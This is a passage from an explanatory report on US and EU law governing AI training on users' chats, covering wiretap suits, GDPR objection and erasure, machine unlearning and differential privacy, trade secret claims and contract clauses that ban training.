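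The federal claim is harder to bring because the host's consent would normally make the recording lawful. But consent is no defense if someone intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. In a newer suit against Granola, a notetaker that doesn't appear in the meeting, the plaintiff says that violations of CIPA and other laws meet this condition. Granola can reply that its purpose was to write notes and improve a product, and that the recording can't be both the interception and the separate wrong. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) also describes a suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant. The caller heard that the call would be recorded, but not that an AI company would keep it to improve its models. She cites SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that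 it uses calls for its own purposes. Disclosing training in a policy may therefore protect a company against a deception charge while giving callers who never saw the policy evidence for a wiretap claim.

**Google Gemini.** Two Google users sued over Gemini features that they said Google had switched on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. On 7 July 2026 the judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, the requirement in federal court that a plaintiff show a concrete injury. The litigation lawyer Vivian Wen explains that the plaintiffs listed sensitive information Gemini could have read, but none that it had read. The judge also refused to consider an order against future use, because the plaintiffs could switch the features off. They have since amended their complaint, so the case was still pending in October.

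The Gemini ruling doesn't conflict with the capability test, which concerns who counts as a third party, not whether anyone suffered harm. Together, though, the two make it difficult for users of a built-in assistant, who have to say what it did with their messages when usually only the company knows. Brewer could at least point to a particular meeting that Otter had transcribed.

**LinkedIn messages.** In January 2025 Alessandro De La Torre sued LinkedIn, accusing it of passing Premium customers' private messages to third parties to train AI. He said that LinkedIn had quietly added a setting in August 2024 that opted users in automatically, and disclosed the practice only when it updated its privacy policy the next month. His claims concerned stored communications, breach of contract and unfair competition, not wiretapping. He withdrew the suit nine days after filing it. ITPro's *LinkedIn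 lawsuit over AI model training withdrawn* reports that he had accepted that LinkedIn hadn't shared the messages. The withdrawal was without prejudice, so he could in principle sue again. No court ruled on whether LinkedIn's change of terms was lawful.

None of this is likely to help with the pasted contract, because the employee deliberately sent the text to the chatbot company. That makes the company the recipient rather than an eavesdropper, and the manager wasn't part of the exchange. The supplier and the manager would have a better wiretap claim if the company had recorded them saying the same things on a call.

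### The pasted contract under both systems

Unless otherwise noted, the table covers an employee using a consumer account. The California duties apply only to companies above the state's thresholds and only to information about California residents.

| Before training | GDPR | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the use | The AI company must have a lawful ground and show that it needs the personal data. | The AI company needs no general lawful ground. In California it must show that the use is proportionate to a disclosed, compatible purpose, or get consent. |
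| Telling the employee | The AI company must explain the training and, if it relies on legitimate interest, let the employee object. | The AI company must not mislead the employee. California requires notice of the purpose, and Connecticut requires a statement about language model training. |
| Telling the manager | The AI company must notify the manager, normally within a month, unless an exception applies. | The AI company generally has no duty to contact the manager individually. |
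| Using the note about the illness | The AI company needs an exception to the ban on processing health data. | HIPAA doesn't apply. In California the AI company must pass the same proportionality test as for other personal information. |
| Using the pricing formula | The GDPR imposes no duty. | The AI company must keep any promise not to train. Trade secret law and contracts may add duties. |
| Training through a business account | The manufacturer must have a lawful ground for sharing the data, and the AI company needs its own ground to train for itself. | In California the manufacturer must have a written contract with the AI company, which may use the data to improve the manufacturer's service but not to serve others. |
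| Changing the terms after the employee has pasted the contract | The AI company must show that the new purpose is compatible or get consent, and must have a lawful ground. | The AI company must not apply the new terms to the stored chat quietly. The safest course is to ask the employee first. |

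## Refusing training and removing information from a trained model

The employee and the manager have much more control over the pasted contract before a company trains on it than afterwards. The employee can turn off the training setting, if the service has one. The manager, who has no account, can object to the training under the GDPR if the company relies on legitimate interest.

### Objecting before training starts

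Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to a company's use of their data, but they have to give reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh those reasons. A manager whose illness is mentioned in the training text would have a strong case, but someone who simply dislikes AI training might not.

For the training that the Cologne court examined, Meta let people opt out without giving reasons. *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* notes that this goes beyond what Article 21 expressly requires, though it follows a suggestion from the EDPB.

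The date of the objection matters. Meta planned to start training on 27 May 2025. Users could still object after that date, but only to future training, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI. Suppose Anna objected on 20 May and Ben on 10 June. Meta should have left Anna's posts out of the training, but it could already have trained on Ben's for two weeks. Ben's objection wouldn't change the resulting model and would only require Meta to leave his posts out of later training.

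The Hamburg authority says that current technology cannot remove the influence of training data from a model. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, takes a similar view in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* and adds that this limitation may conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure.

Even an early objection didn't cover other people's posts about the user. People without a Meta account had to use a different form, which asked for more detail and supporting documents. According to HmbBfDI, users couldn't object at all to Meta's training on what they typed to its chatbot. If Meta relies on legitimate interest for that training too, the lack of a way to object is hard to reconcile with Article 21, which has no exception for chats.

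The manager, who probably doesn't know about the training, could write to every large AI company as a precaution. Each company would then have to recognise the manager in other people's chats.

### Asking what a company has trained on

People can also ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. In June 2023, someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all of their personal data that it had used to train any model. They were unhappy with the answer and complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes the outcome.

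OpenAI said it doesn't link its training data to people's identities and has no index for looking people up. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this wouldn't find every mention of a person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

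Before OpenAI gave this explanation, the complainant had said they were still dissatisfied, but they didn't reply when the Irish regulator asked for their view of it. The regulator treated the complaint as resolved and closed it in May 2025, almost two years after the original request, without ever deciding whether OpenAI's search was good enough.

Four Canadian regulators examined OpenAI's approach in more depth in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). They focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. OpenAI told the regulators that it gives a person access to training data only if it can link the data to that person alone, for example through an email address or phone number. Otherwise, it says only whether the person's name appears.

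Better masking makes such a search less useful. If OpenAI's filter removes the manager's email address from the supplier contract, a search for that address will find nothing, even though the note about the illness may still be there. The federal regulator suggested that information OpenAI can't link to one individual may not be that person's personal information. That seems too generous to OpenAI if the remaining details still identify one manager in a small trade.

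The employee can more easily get a copy of their own chats, using ChatGPT's export tool, but they may not be able to delete every copy. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it keeps conversations used in training for up to three years. OpenAI has separated these conversations from users' accounts, so it may have trouble finding one when the user asks to have it deleted.

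### Complaints about correction and erasure

In Europe, complaints about correction and erasure have moved slowly. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said correction wasn't possible. The case reached the Irish regulator's complaints unit in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending late that year.

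In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway over a ChatGPT answer that falsely said a user had been accused of murdering two of his children and trying to murder the third. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. Ireland took over this case too, and it was still pending in early 2026. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik had complained in Poland in August 2023 after OpenAI refused to correct errors in a biography of him. According to CPO Magazine, that investigation was still open in 2024.

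Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. Cross-Border Data Forum also reports that no other European regulator has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. One likely reason is that OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, which made Ireland the lead regulator for continuing breaches.

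The noyb and Polish complaints are about false statements, not private chats, but the Norwegian case could help the manager because noyb wants the regulator to order a change to the model itself.

### Blocking what the model can say

When someone asks OpenAI to delete their information, the company blocks the verified information from ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of future training. It doesn't edit the model's weights. It told the Canadian regulators that it has no record of which training example changed which weight.

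OpenAI blocks a name by adding it to a list and checking prompts and answers against it. It does this only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking, which the regulators thought would often be impossible. It may also refuse if the person is a public figure, which it generally judges by whether they have a Wikipedia page. It can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest.

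A name filter would keep most people who ask ChatGPT about the manager from getting an answer. It might miss an answer that leaves out the name, such as a statement that the supplier's sales manager is seriously ill. The filter also works only when the company runs it. If the company has published the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Blocking is even less suitable for the pricing formula. OpenAI's procedure is for personal information, and the supplier would have to give OpenAI the formula so that the filter could recognise it. The model could still explain the same method in different words.

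### Retraining the model without the data

A company can remove the contract's influence by retraining the model from scratch without it, provided the company finds every copy. But retraining is often computationally infeasible for large models, according to *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026). A company could instead collect deletion requests and apply them all when it next trains a model from scratch. The old model would still contain whatever it had memorised for as long as the company kept that model in use.

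*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a simple sum to show that even perfect retraining can reveal information. Suppose a firm reports that its staff took 212 sick days in total, then changes the total to 180 after Alice deletes her record. Anyone who saw both totals can work out that Alice took 32 days. Someone with copies of a model from before and after a deletion could try a similar comparison, though it would be much harder with a language model.

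### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One simple method reverses the training rule for the text the model should forget:

w′ = w + η∇L(w, x)

Because of the plus sign, the update changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting the contract, x. The company usually also keeps training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. This takes far less computation than retraining, but showing that it worked is difficult. Ideally, nobody should be able to recover anything about the deleted data. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), researchers still don't have a good understanding of how well most methods meet that standard.

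The simplest test is to ask the unlearned model about the deleted text and check that it can't answer. But a model that passes this test may be able to answer again after the company compresses it. Companies often compress models by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. With four bits per weight, only 16 values are available, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest one. If unlearning has changed a weight only slightly, rounding can undo the change, just as rounding to the nearest dollar turns $9.99 back into $10.

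*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that even a large unlearning step changed each weight in an eight-billion-weight model by about 0.000001, while the rounding steps were about 0.00084 wide. The forgotten knowledge returned after four-bit compression with every method of this kind that the study tested, with recovery gaps of 0.06 to 0.07. The paper also cites a 2025 study that found recovery of up to 83%, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the method and the measure. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) tested language and classification tasks, including one with misinformation from Twitter, and found that the forgotten knowledge returned almost entirely with existing methods.

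Newer methods can do better. Mishra and Mehreen make the model's internal scores for forgotten examples differ from the original scores by at least half a rounding step, so the difference survives compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead changes how the compression treats the affected weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested another method on news articles and books. The scores below show how much of the forgotten material the model still reproduced or retained, so lower is better.

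| Forgotten material | Before compression | After four-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| News, word-for-word recall | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| News, knowledge of the content | 19.4 | 28.8 |
| Books, word-for-word recall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Books, knowledge of the content | 30.9 | 25.5 |

The forgetting lasted for the books but partly failed for the news. Successful forgetting wouldn't require knowledge scores of zero, since a model that had never seen an article might guess some answers or have learned them from other sources. But a person asking a company to remove information about their illness from a model couldn't tell beforehand whether the removal would last, as it did for the books, or partly fail, as it did for the news.

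Asking the same question many times can also recover removed information. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises tests that look only at the model's most likely answer, because chatbots normally choose among several likely words. If the model picks the first piece of a forgotten fact, it becomes more likely to produce the rest. If a model reveals the manager's diagnosis in 1% of its answers, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

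Further training may also bring back removed information, and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tests it as a recovery method, along with prompting and compression. A company that offers unlearning to the manager should therefore test the model in the form customers use, ask each question many times, and test again after every update.

### Limiting what a model learns from each record

Differential privacy works during training. The company caps the size of the change each example can make to the weights, then adds random noise. Because of the noise, the same data can produce different models, so the guarantee is about probabilities:

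P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D is a training set that includes the contract, D′ is the same set without it, and M is the training process. S is any set of possible outcomes, such as all the models that would reveal the manager's illness when asked. In words, the probability of an outcome in S with the contract in the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, means more privacy.

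At ε = 1, the multiplier is e, or about 2.7. If a model trained without the contract would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the illness, a model trained with it has at most about a 2.7-in-a-million chance, ignoring δ. The model can still learn about the illness from other documents.

The guarantee weakens quickly when several records contain the same information. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that protecting a group of n related records at a given ε requires a budget of ε/n for each record. If each record has a budget of 1, the group's budget is n, and a larger budget means weaker protection.

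| Related records, each at ε = 1 | Largest multiplier | Highest possible chance, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | About 10^434 | 100% |

Differential privacy would protect the manager's illness well if someone pasted it once, but it would give no meaningful guarantee for a pricing method that appears in 1,000 documents. The model wouldn't necessarily learn the method, but it could, because differential privacy is designed to let a model learn general patterns while hiding individual examples, and training treats a method repeated across that many documents as a general pattern.

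A company can choose what counts as one record. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that a privacy guarantee for each prompt gives weaker protection to a person who contributes many prompts. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes a stronger version that treats everything from one user or entity as a single record. If an AI company treated all of the manufacturer's chats as one record, the guarantee could cover the pricing method in them. But the supplier's other customers may discuss the same method in their own accounts, which would count as separate records.

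### The largest private models and their quality

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model as the largest open one trained from the start with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence separately. For a short document that appeared seven times, the multiplier could therefore reach e^14, or about 1.2 million.

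In practice the model did better than that worst case suggests. The VaultGemma team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorised text, even allowing for small differences, but they found some in every comparable Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

But VaultGemma performed much worse than a newer Gemma model of the same size, and about as well as GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

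| Test, % correct | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, no differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google Research's *VaultGemma* adds that differential privacy makes training less stable and requires more computation and much larger batches of examples.

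A company can also train a model normally and use differential privacy only in a later stage, called fine-tuning. Google has done this with models of several billion weights, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026). This method leaves the original training data unprotected, but it might suit a company that trains first on web pages and later on users' chats.

Fine-tuning this way still makes a model less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of which the model couldn't have known about. They then asked it to write articles on those topics and measured what share of its claims the real articles supported. The share was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The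 model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned almost nothing from the articles. It made up false facts in place of the ones it had failed to learn. Even at ε = 8, the formal multiplier is about 3,000, so the company would give up accuracy for a fairly weak guarantee.

### Which options count as erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a company must erase personal data on request if, for example, it processed the data unlawfully. The manager would have a strong claim to have the note about the illness erased, because training on it was probably unlawful. But Article 17 doesn't specify how a company should erase something from a model's weights. If the model contains no personal data, there is nothing to erase, so the manager may first have to show that the model memorised the note.

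| Option | Effect on the existing model | Does it count as erasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the stored chat | None | Yes for the chat, but not for anything the model memorised |
| Leaving the data out of future training | None | Unsettled; the Data Protection Commission closed a complaint after OpenAI promised this, without ruling on it |
| Blocking answers | The weights stay the same | Doubtful under the GDPR, because the data remain in the weights; accepted by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada alongside other measures |
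| Retraining without the data | A new model replaces it | It should, if the company deletes the data and withdraws the old model |
| Machine unlearning | The weights change | Only if the company can show that nobody can reasonably recover the data |
| Differential privacy | It limits what the model learns | No, but it may help show that the model contains no personal data to erase |

The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had broken the law in how it handled deletion for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal regulator then accepted OpenAI's newer measures as adequate, given the technical difficulties, on the understanding that the company would keep looking for better solutions. Quebec's regulator took note of the measures but said it would judge each case on its facts. Canadian privacy laws mostly give people a right to withdraw consent rather than an explicit right to deletion, so the federal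 decision is a weak guide to the GDPR.

In California, where the law depends on what an AI system can output, blocking outputs might do more for a user who asks for deletion. The manager has no right to have the employee's chat deleted.

The Digital Omnibus could relax the EU's rules on health and other sensitive data. According to ztfr.eu, the Commission proposed letting developers protect such data instead of erasing it if erasure would take disproportionate effort. The Council, which represents the EU's governments, wants to allow this only if erasure is impossible or "manifestly disproportionate", and to require regular checks that the protection works. Under either version, a company that finds information about the manager's illness in its model might be able to keep the model and block answers that reveal the illness.

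The supplier has none of these GDPR rights over the pricing formula, so it has to rely on trade secret law and on any promises its customers and their AI companies have made.

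## Protecting business information through trade secret law and contract

A supplier can't use the GDPR to protect its pricing formula, because the regulation doesn't cover information about companies as such. The supplier has to rely mainly on trade secret law and contract. Trade secret law can apply to a chatbot company that never signed an agreement, but only if the formula is still secret and the company wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed it. A contract can ban training on the formula, but it generally binds only the parties.

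### The elements of a trade secret

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers almost any business information, including formulas and methods, however the owner stores it. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

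The European Union's (2016) directive uses nearly the same test. It makes clear that a combination can be secret even if people in the trade know its parts. A formula that weights a published steel price and a standard labour index in an unusual way could therefore qualify. It probably has the required value too, since a rival who knew it could bid just below the supplier.

AI may make secrecy harder to maintain. If a chatbot could work out the formula from published prices, a court might find it "readily ascertainable", and the supplier would lose protection even if nobody had leaked it. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026), no reported decision has dealt with this, but courts will probably treat AI like any other way of searching public sources. It seems premature to expect, as some commentators do, that most trade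 secrets will disappear this way. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) predicts that AI will make some existing secrets less valuable and create new kinds. It would also matter whether the chatbot had worked from public prices or from a contract someone had pasted into it, and a user who received the formula usually couldn't tell which.

The owner must then show misappropriation. Under US law, a company misappropriates a secret if it acquires the secret when it knows, or should know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy. A company also misappropriates a secret by using or disclosing it without consent when the company knows, or should know, that the secret came with a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. The EU rules are similar, and they expressly count breaking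 a contractual limit on use as a violation.

The table applies these elements to two cases. In the second, an AI vendor's business contract lets it use a firm's documents only to provide the service, but the vendor also trains a shared model on them.

| Element | Employee pastes the supply contract into a personal account | AI vendor trains beyond its licence |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Doubtful, because the chatbot company may owe nobody a duty to keep the formula confidential | Intact while the vendor has that duty and the model hasn't revealed the secret |
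| Value | Unchanged until rivals learn the formula | Falls if rivals get the benefit through the model |
| Reasonable measures | Depends on what the two firms had done before the paste | The vendor's contract helps, along with the firm's own controls |
| Wrongful acquisition | Hard to show, because the company received the text from a user and had no reason to suspect a breach | Usually none at first, because the firm handed over the documents willingly |
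| Wrongful use | Possible once the company knows, or should know, that the employee had no right to share the text | Likely, if training counts as use |
| Wrongful disclosure | The paste itself may qualify, because the manufacturer had promised confidentiality | Only if the secret reaches someone else |

In the employee's case, much depends on what the chatbot company knew. The word "confidential" at the top of the contract might not be enough to show knowledge if only software read it. The supplier should therefore write to the company as soon as it learns of the paste, identifying the account and the date without repeating the formula. In the EU, the company can become liable for using the secret after such a notice. US law also covers secrets acquired by accident or mistake, but only if the recipient learned of the accident or mistake before a "material change" in its position. A company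 that had finished training could argue that its position had already changed. The supplier may learn of the paste too late, or never, because the manufacturer has little reason to report its own breach.

### Whether a paste destroys the secret

American courts start from *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticides. The chemical company Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data that had cost more than $23.6 million to develop, and the agency could use that data when it considered rivals' applications. The Court held that trade secrets are property, but that owners lose their right if they disclose the secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential.

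Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on the rules in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before October 1972, the law did not expressly guarantee confidentiality, and the Court found that Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would keep designated trade secrets confidential and not use them for other companies' applications. Breaking that guarantee could amount to taking Monsanto's property. From October 1978, the law allowed the agency to use data for rivals' applications after ten years, so using data submitted on those terms did not take Monsanto's property.

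The case concerned the government's constitutional duties, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy. A user who accepts consumer terms that allow training resembles Monsanto after 1978, while a business customer with a promise of no training resembles Monsanto in the middle period. Justice O'Connor, who dissented in part, added that a company might accept internal use of its secrets without accepting publication. On her reasoning, someone who lets a chatbot company train on a document hasn't necessarily agreed that the model may repeat it to strangers.

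In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the Monsanto rule to ChatGPT in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. Rebecca Trinidad said OpenAI had taken and sold AI "frameworks" she had developed in her chats. The court dismissed her claim because she had shared the ideas with OpenAI and hadn't alleged any measures to keep them secret. She replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the chatbot's output, but the court held that owning information doesn't make it secret. She also argued that the terms were too one-sided to bind her, which the court thought made no difference to whether she had protected the information.

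Trinidad had no lawyer, and she told the court that she had published her work online, so the case was a poor test of the law. The supplier's position is also different. Trinidad shared her own ideas, while the supplier shared its formula only under a confidentiality clause, which the manufacturer's employee then broke. The supplier can argue that the Monsanto rule applies only when owners disclose their own secrets, and that its customer disclosed the formula without permission. The manufacturer would find that argument harder to make about its own secrets, because the employee worked for it.

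A ruling on legal privilege a month later also worried companies. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to draft about 31 documents on his defence, without his lawyers' direction. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read them. One reason was that Heppner couldn't have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on chats and disclose data to third parties, including regulators. The judge relied on what the policy permitted and didn't discuss whether Heppner's own account allowed training.

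IPWatchdog overstates the risk to trade secrets when it concludes from these two cases that putting confidential information into a public AI service without safeguards is "legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world". Rakoff had a separate reason for his decision, that Claude isn't a lawyer, and Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) points out that he applied ordinary privilege rules. Also, if the formula stays on the chatbot company's server, the supplier's rivals still don't know it. The stronger lesson from Heppner is that consumer terms make it hard to argue that the chatbot company had a duty to keep the text confidential.

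Six weeks after Heppner, a judge in Colorado was more protective of users' privacy. Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was using AI to prepare a discrimination case against his former employer. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell held that his preparatory work could keep its legal protection even though AI companies collect such data for training. She compared this with Gmail, whose users keep some privacy although Google can access their messages.

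The judge thought people could expect some privacy in their own chats, but she considered ordinary AI accounts unsafe for someone else's secrets. She barred both sides from putting confidential documents from the case into AI services that lacked certain contractual safeguards. She added that the existing confidentiality order might already prohibit such uploads, even though it didn't mention AI. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer may have broken an old confidentiality clause when its employee pasted the contract.

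### What counts as reasonable measures

In 2023, Samsung employees put company secrets into ChatGPT, and the company responded by banning the tool (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). A ban can protect secrets that employees haven't yet disclosed, but not those they already have. Courts judge a firm's protective measures as they stood at the time of the alleged misappropriation, according to the National Law Review.

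The measures a business takes to protect a secret don't have to be perfect. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a case in which a software owner alleged that it had made employees sign confidentiality agreements. A federal appeals court found this sufficient for the claim to proceed, and stressed that whether measures are sufficient depends on the secret and its context. The owner might need more evidence at trial, particularly if it knew its staff used chatbots and had given them no instructions.

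A business account should help protect trade secrets if the vendor promises not to train on the company's data, because that promise resembles a confidentiality agreement with a consultant. IPWatchdog says it is unsettled whether a court would accept the account alone as sufficient protection, and recommends that companies also train staff, restrict access, keep logs and write rules on what staff may enter. It also warns that an opponent could use the text a vendor keeps to detect abuse against the company. That objection seems weak if the vendor must keep the text confidential, since firms have long let lawyers and accountants hold copies of their secrets.

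The rules have to cover tools other than chatbots. In *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, which Troutman Pepper Locke also describes, an employer accused one of its salespeople of capturing private meetings with AI transcription software and still being able to open the recordings after he lost his job.

### How a shared model can pass on a firm's methods

A firm can take all these measures and still lose the benefit of its secret without anyone seeing a document. Brown calls this a knowledge leak. Suppose an AI vendor receives the supplier's invoices after software has removed every name, date and product code. Three of them show costs of $100, $250 and $400 and prices of $114, $285 and $456. Each price is cost plus 14%, which reveals the supplier's pricing formula even though no invoice states it. A model trained on thousands of such invoices could learn the formula and use it when a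 rival asks how to price a bid.

Real pricing formulas are more complicated, but models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. Combining many records can reveal a method that nobody could see in any single record.

Brown pays particular attention to how a firm organises its records. A manufacturer might sort equipment failures into categories that took years to develop, and those categories show which differences it has found important. It may also keep an approved manual that collects its rules, exceptions and past mistakes. Each is more useful to a rival than any single failure report, and neither has to mention a person.

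Brown offers an argument and an example, but no documented case in which a rival gained. The size of the risk probably depends on the model. One supplier's invoices would be a tiny part of a general chatbot's training data. But if a vendor trains a tool on records from six firms in the same trade and sells it to all of them, one firm's methods could make up much of the information in the model. Google's planned purchase of Spirit Airlines' business records raises the same question on a larger scale.

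### Whether learning from a secret is "use"

A vendor that trains on a customer's documents to build a better product seems to be using them in the ordinary sense of the word. It shouldn't matter that the method ends up as numbers in a model, because US law protects a secret however someone stores it. The EU directive may apply even more clearly to the invoices, because it covers unauthorised copying of documents "from which the trade secret can be deduced", which could include copying them into a training set.

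The vendor could reasonably reply that it learned the pattern from other customers, that the model picked up general knowledge of the trade rather than anyone's secret, or that nobody told it which information was secret. In 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected an argument similar to the last of these in a dispute between Ford and the software company Versata. According to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Circuit Declines to Impose Heightened Knowledge Requirement for Combination Trade Secrets*, Ford said that Versata had given it hundreds of documents without identifying the combination of features that made up the secret. The ruling should help customers whose methods are spread across many files.

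The customer still has to describe the secret in court, and a growing number of courts require "sufficient particularity", according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A pricing formula like cost plus 14% is easy to describe, but it is much harder to describe what a model learned from twenty years of failure reports. If the model found a warning sign the manufacturer had never noticed, it isn't clear that the manufacturer had a secret method to lose, even though its records were secret.

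Musk's company xAI alleged that engineers had taken its source code and other confidential material before moving to OpenAI. A judge dismissed its trade secret claim against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had described what the engineers did but not anything OpenAI itself had done. In June she dismissed it again without allowing another attempt, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A customer suing its own AI vendor would start from a better position, because the vendor received the documents directly. But in California, merely having a secret isn't misappropriation, so a vendor that kept the invoices longer than agreed would break its contract but not necessarily trade secret law.

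The rival who benefits from the shared model is harder to sue. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), Silvaco accused Intel of misappropriation for licensing software from a firm that had allegedly taken Silvaco's source code. A California appeals court ruled for Intel, which had only the finished program and had never possessed the source code. The court compared Intel to a diner who eats a pie without knowing that the chef stole the recipe (Law Journal Newsletters, 2011). A rival that asks a model for advice could similarly argue that it received only the model's output and never possessed the secret itself.

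Other American courts have disagreed. Sunstein's *Overzealous Trade Secret Plaintiff Gets His Just Desserts* mentions a Utah case in which a software customer was liable because it knew that the seller had obtained the underlying code improperly. Bradford and Jaffré's *The Uncertain Protection of "Derivative" Trade Secrets* finds no consensus on products made with a trade secret. The pie comparison also works less well for a chatbot, because a user can ask it for the recipe. If the model explains the supplier's formula to a rival, the rival has learned the secret itself, but has probably done nothing wrong until it has reason to suspect where the formula came from.

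In the EU, a rival's products could be "infringing goods" if their design or production "significantly benefits" from a secret that someone used unlawfully. Here too, the rival must have known this or had reason to know. An online chatbot may not count as goods, but the directive's preamble also calls for court orders against using secrets to provide services.

A firm could also receive someone else's secret by accident. Mondaq's *Verbatim Recall in LLMs* discusses research in which further training on one author's books led a model to reproduce text by more than thirty other authors. If the same thing happens with business documents, a manufacturer that further trains a commercial model on its own records might find another firm's secrets in the model's answers.

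### Writing a contract that bans training

With a contractual ban on training, a firm doesn't have to prove that its information is a trade secret or that training is a use of it. But the wording has to be tight. This invented clause would give the supplier very little protection:

> The vendor will not sell customer data. It may use customer data to provide, maintain and improve its services, and may use aggregated or de-identified data for any lawful purpose. It may change these terms by posting a new version on its website.

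Under this clause, the vendor could train a shared model on every invoice. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) warns that permission to "improve", "build" or "enhance" a product can extend to training, even in contracts written before generative AI existed. Even if the customer struck out "improve", the vendor could still remove the names and train on the rest.

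The contract should start with a ban on using the customer's material to train or improve any model. If the ban covers only "large language models" or "our foundation models", the vendor could still train a smaller safety filter or help a partner train a model. The contract can make an exception for a model that only the customer will use.

The definition of the material determines how much the ban covers. It should include the chatbot's answers, because a summary of the supply contract may contain the pricing formula. It should also include anything the vendor makes from the material, with explicit mention of derived, aggregated and de-identified data. Otherwise the vendor could use a model to write invoices that imitate the real ones, then train on those. The vendor does need some usage records to send bills and plan capacity, so the contract can let it keep counts and timings that reveal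 nothing about the content.

The contract needs to limit separately how long a vendor keeps documents, because the vendor can't misuse or lose what it no longer has. If the vendor insists on keeping suspicious chats for safety reviews, the contract can prohibit any other use of them. Many software products send customers' text to another company's model, so the same limits must apply to every subcontractor.

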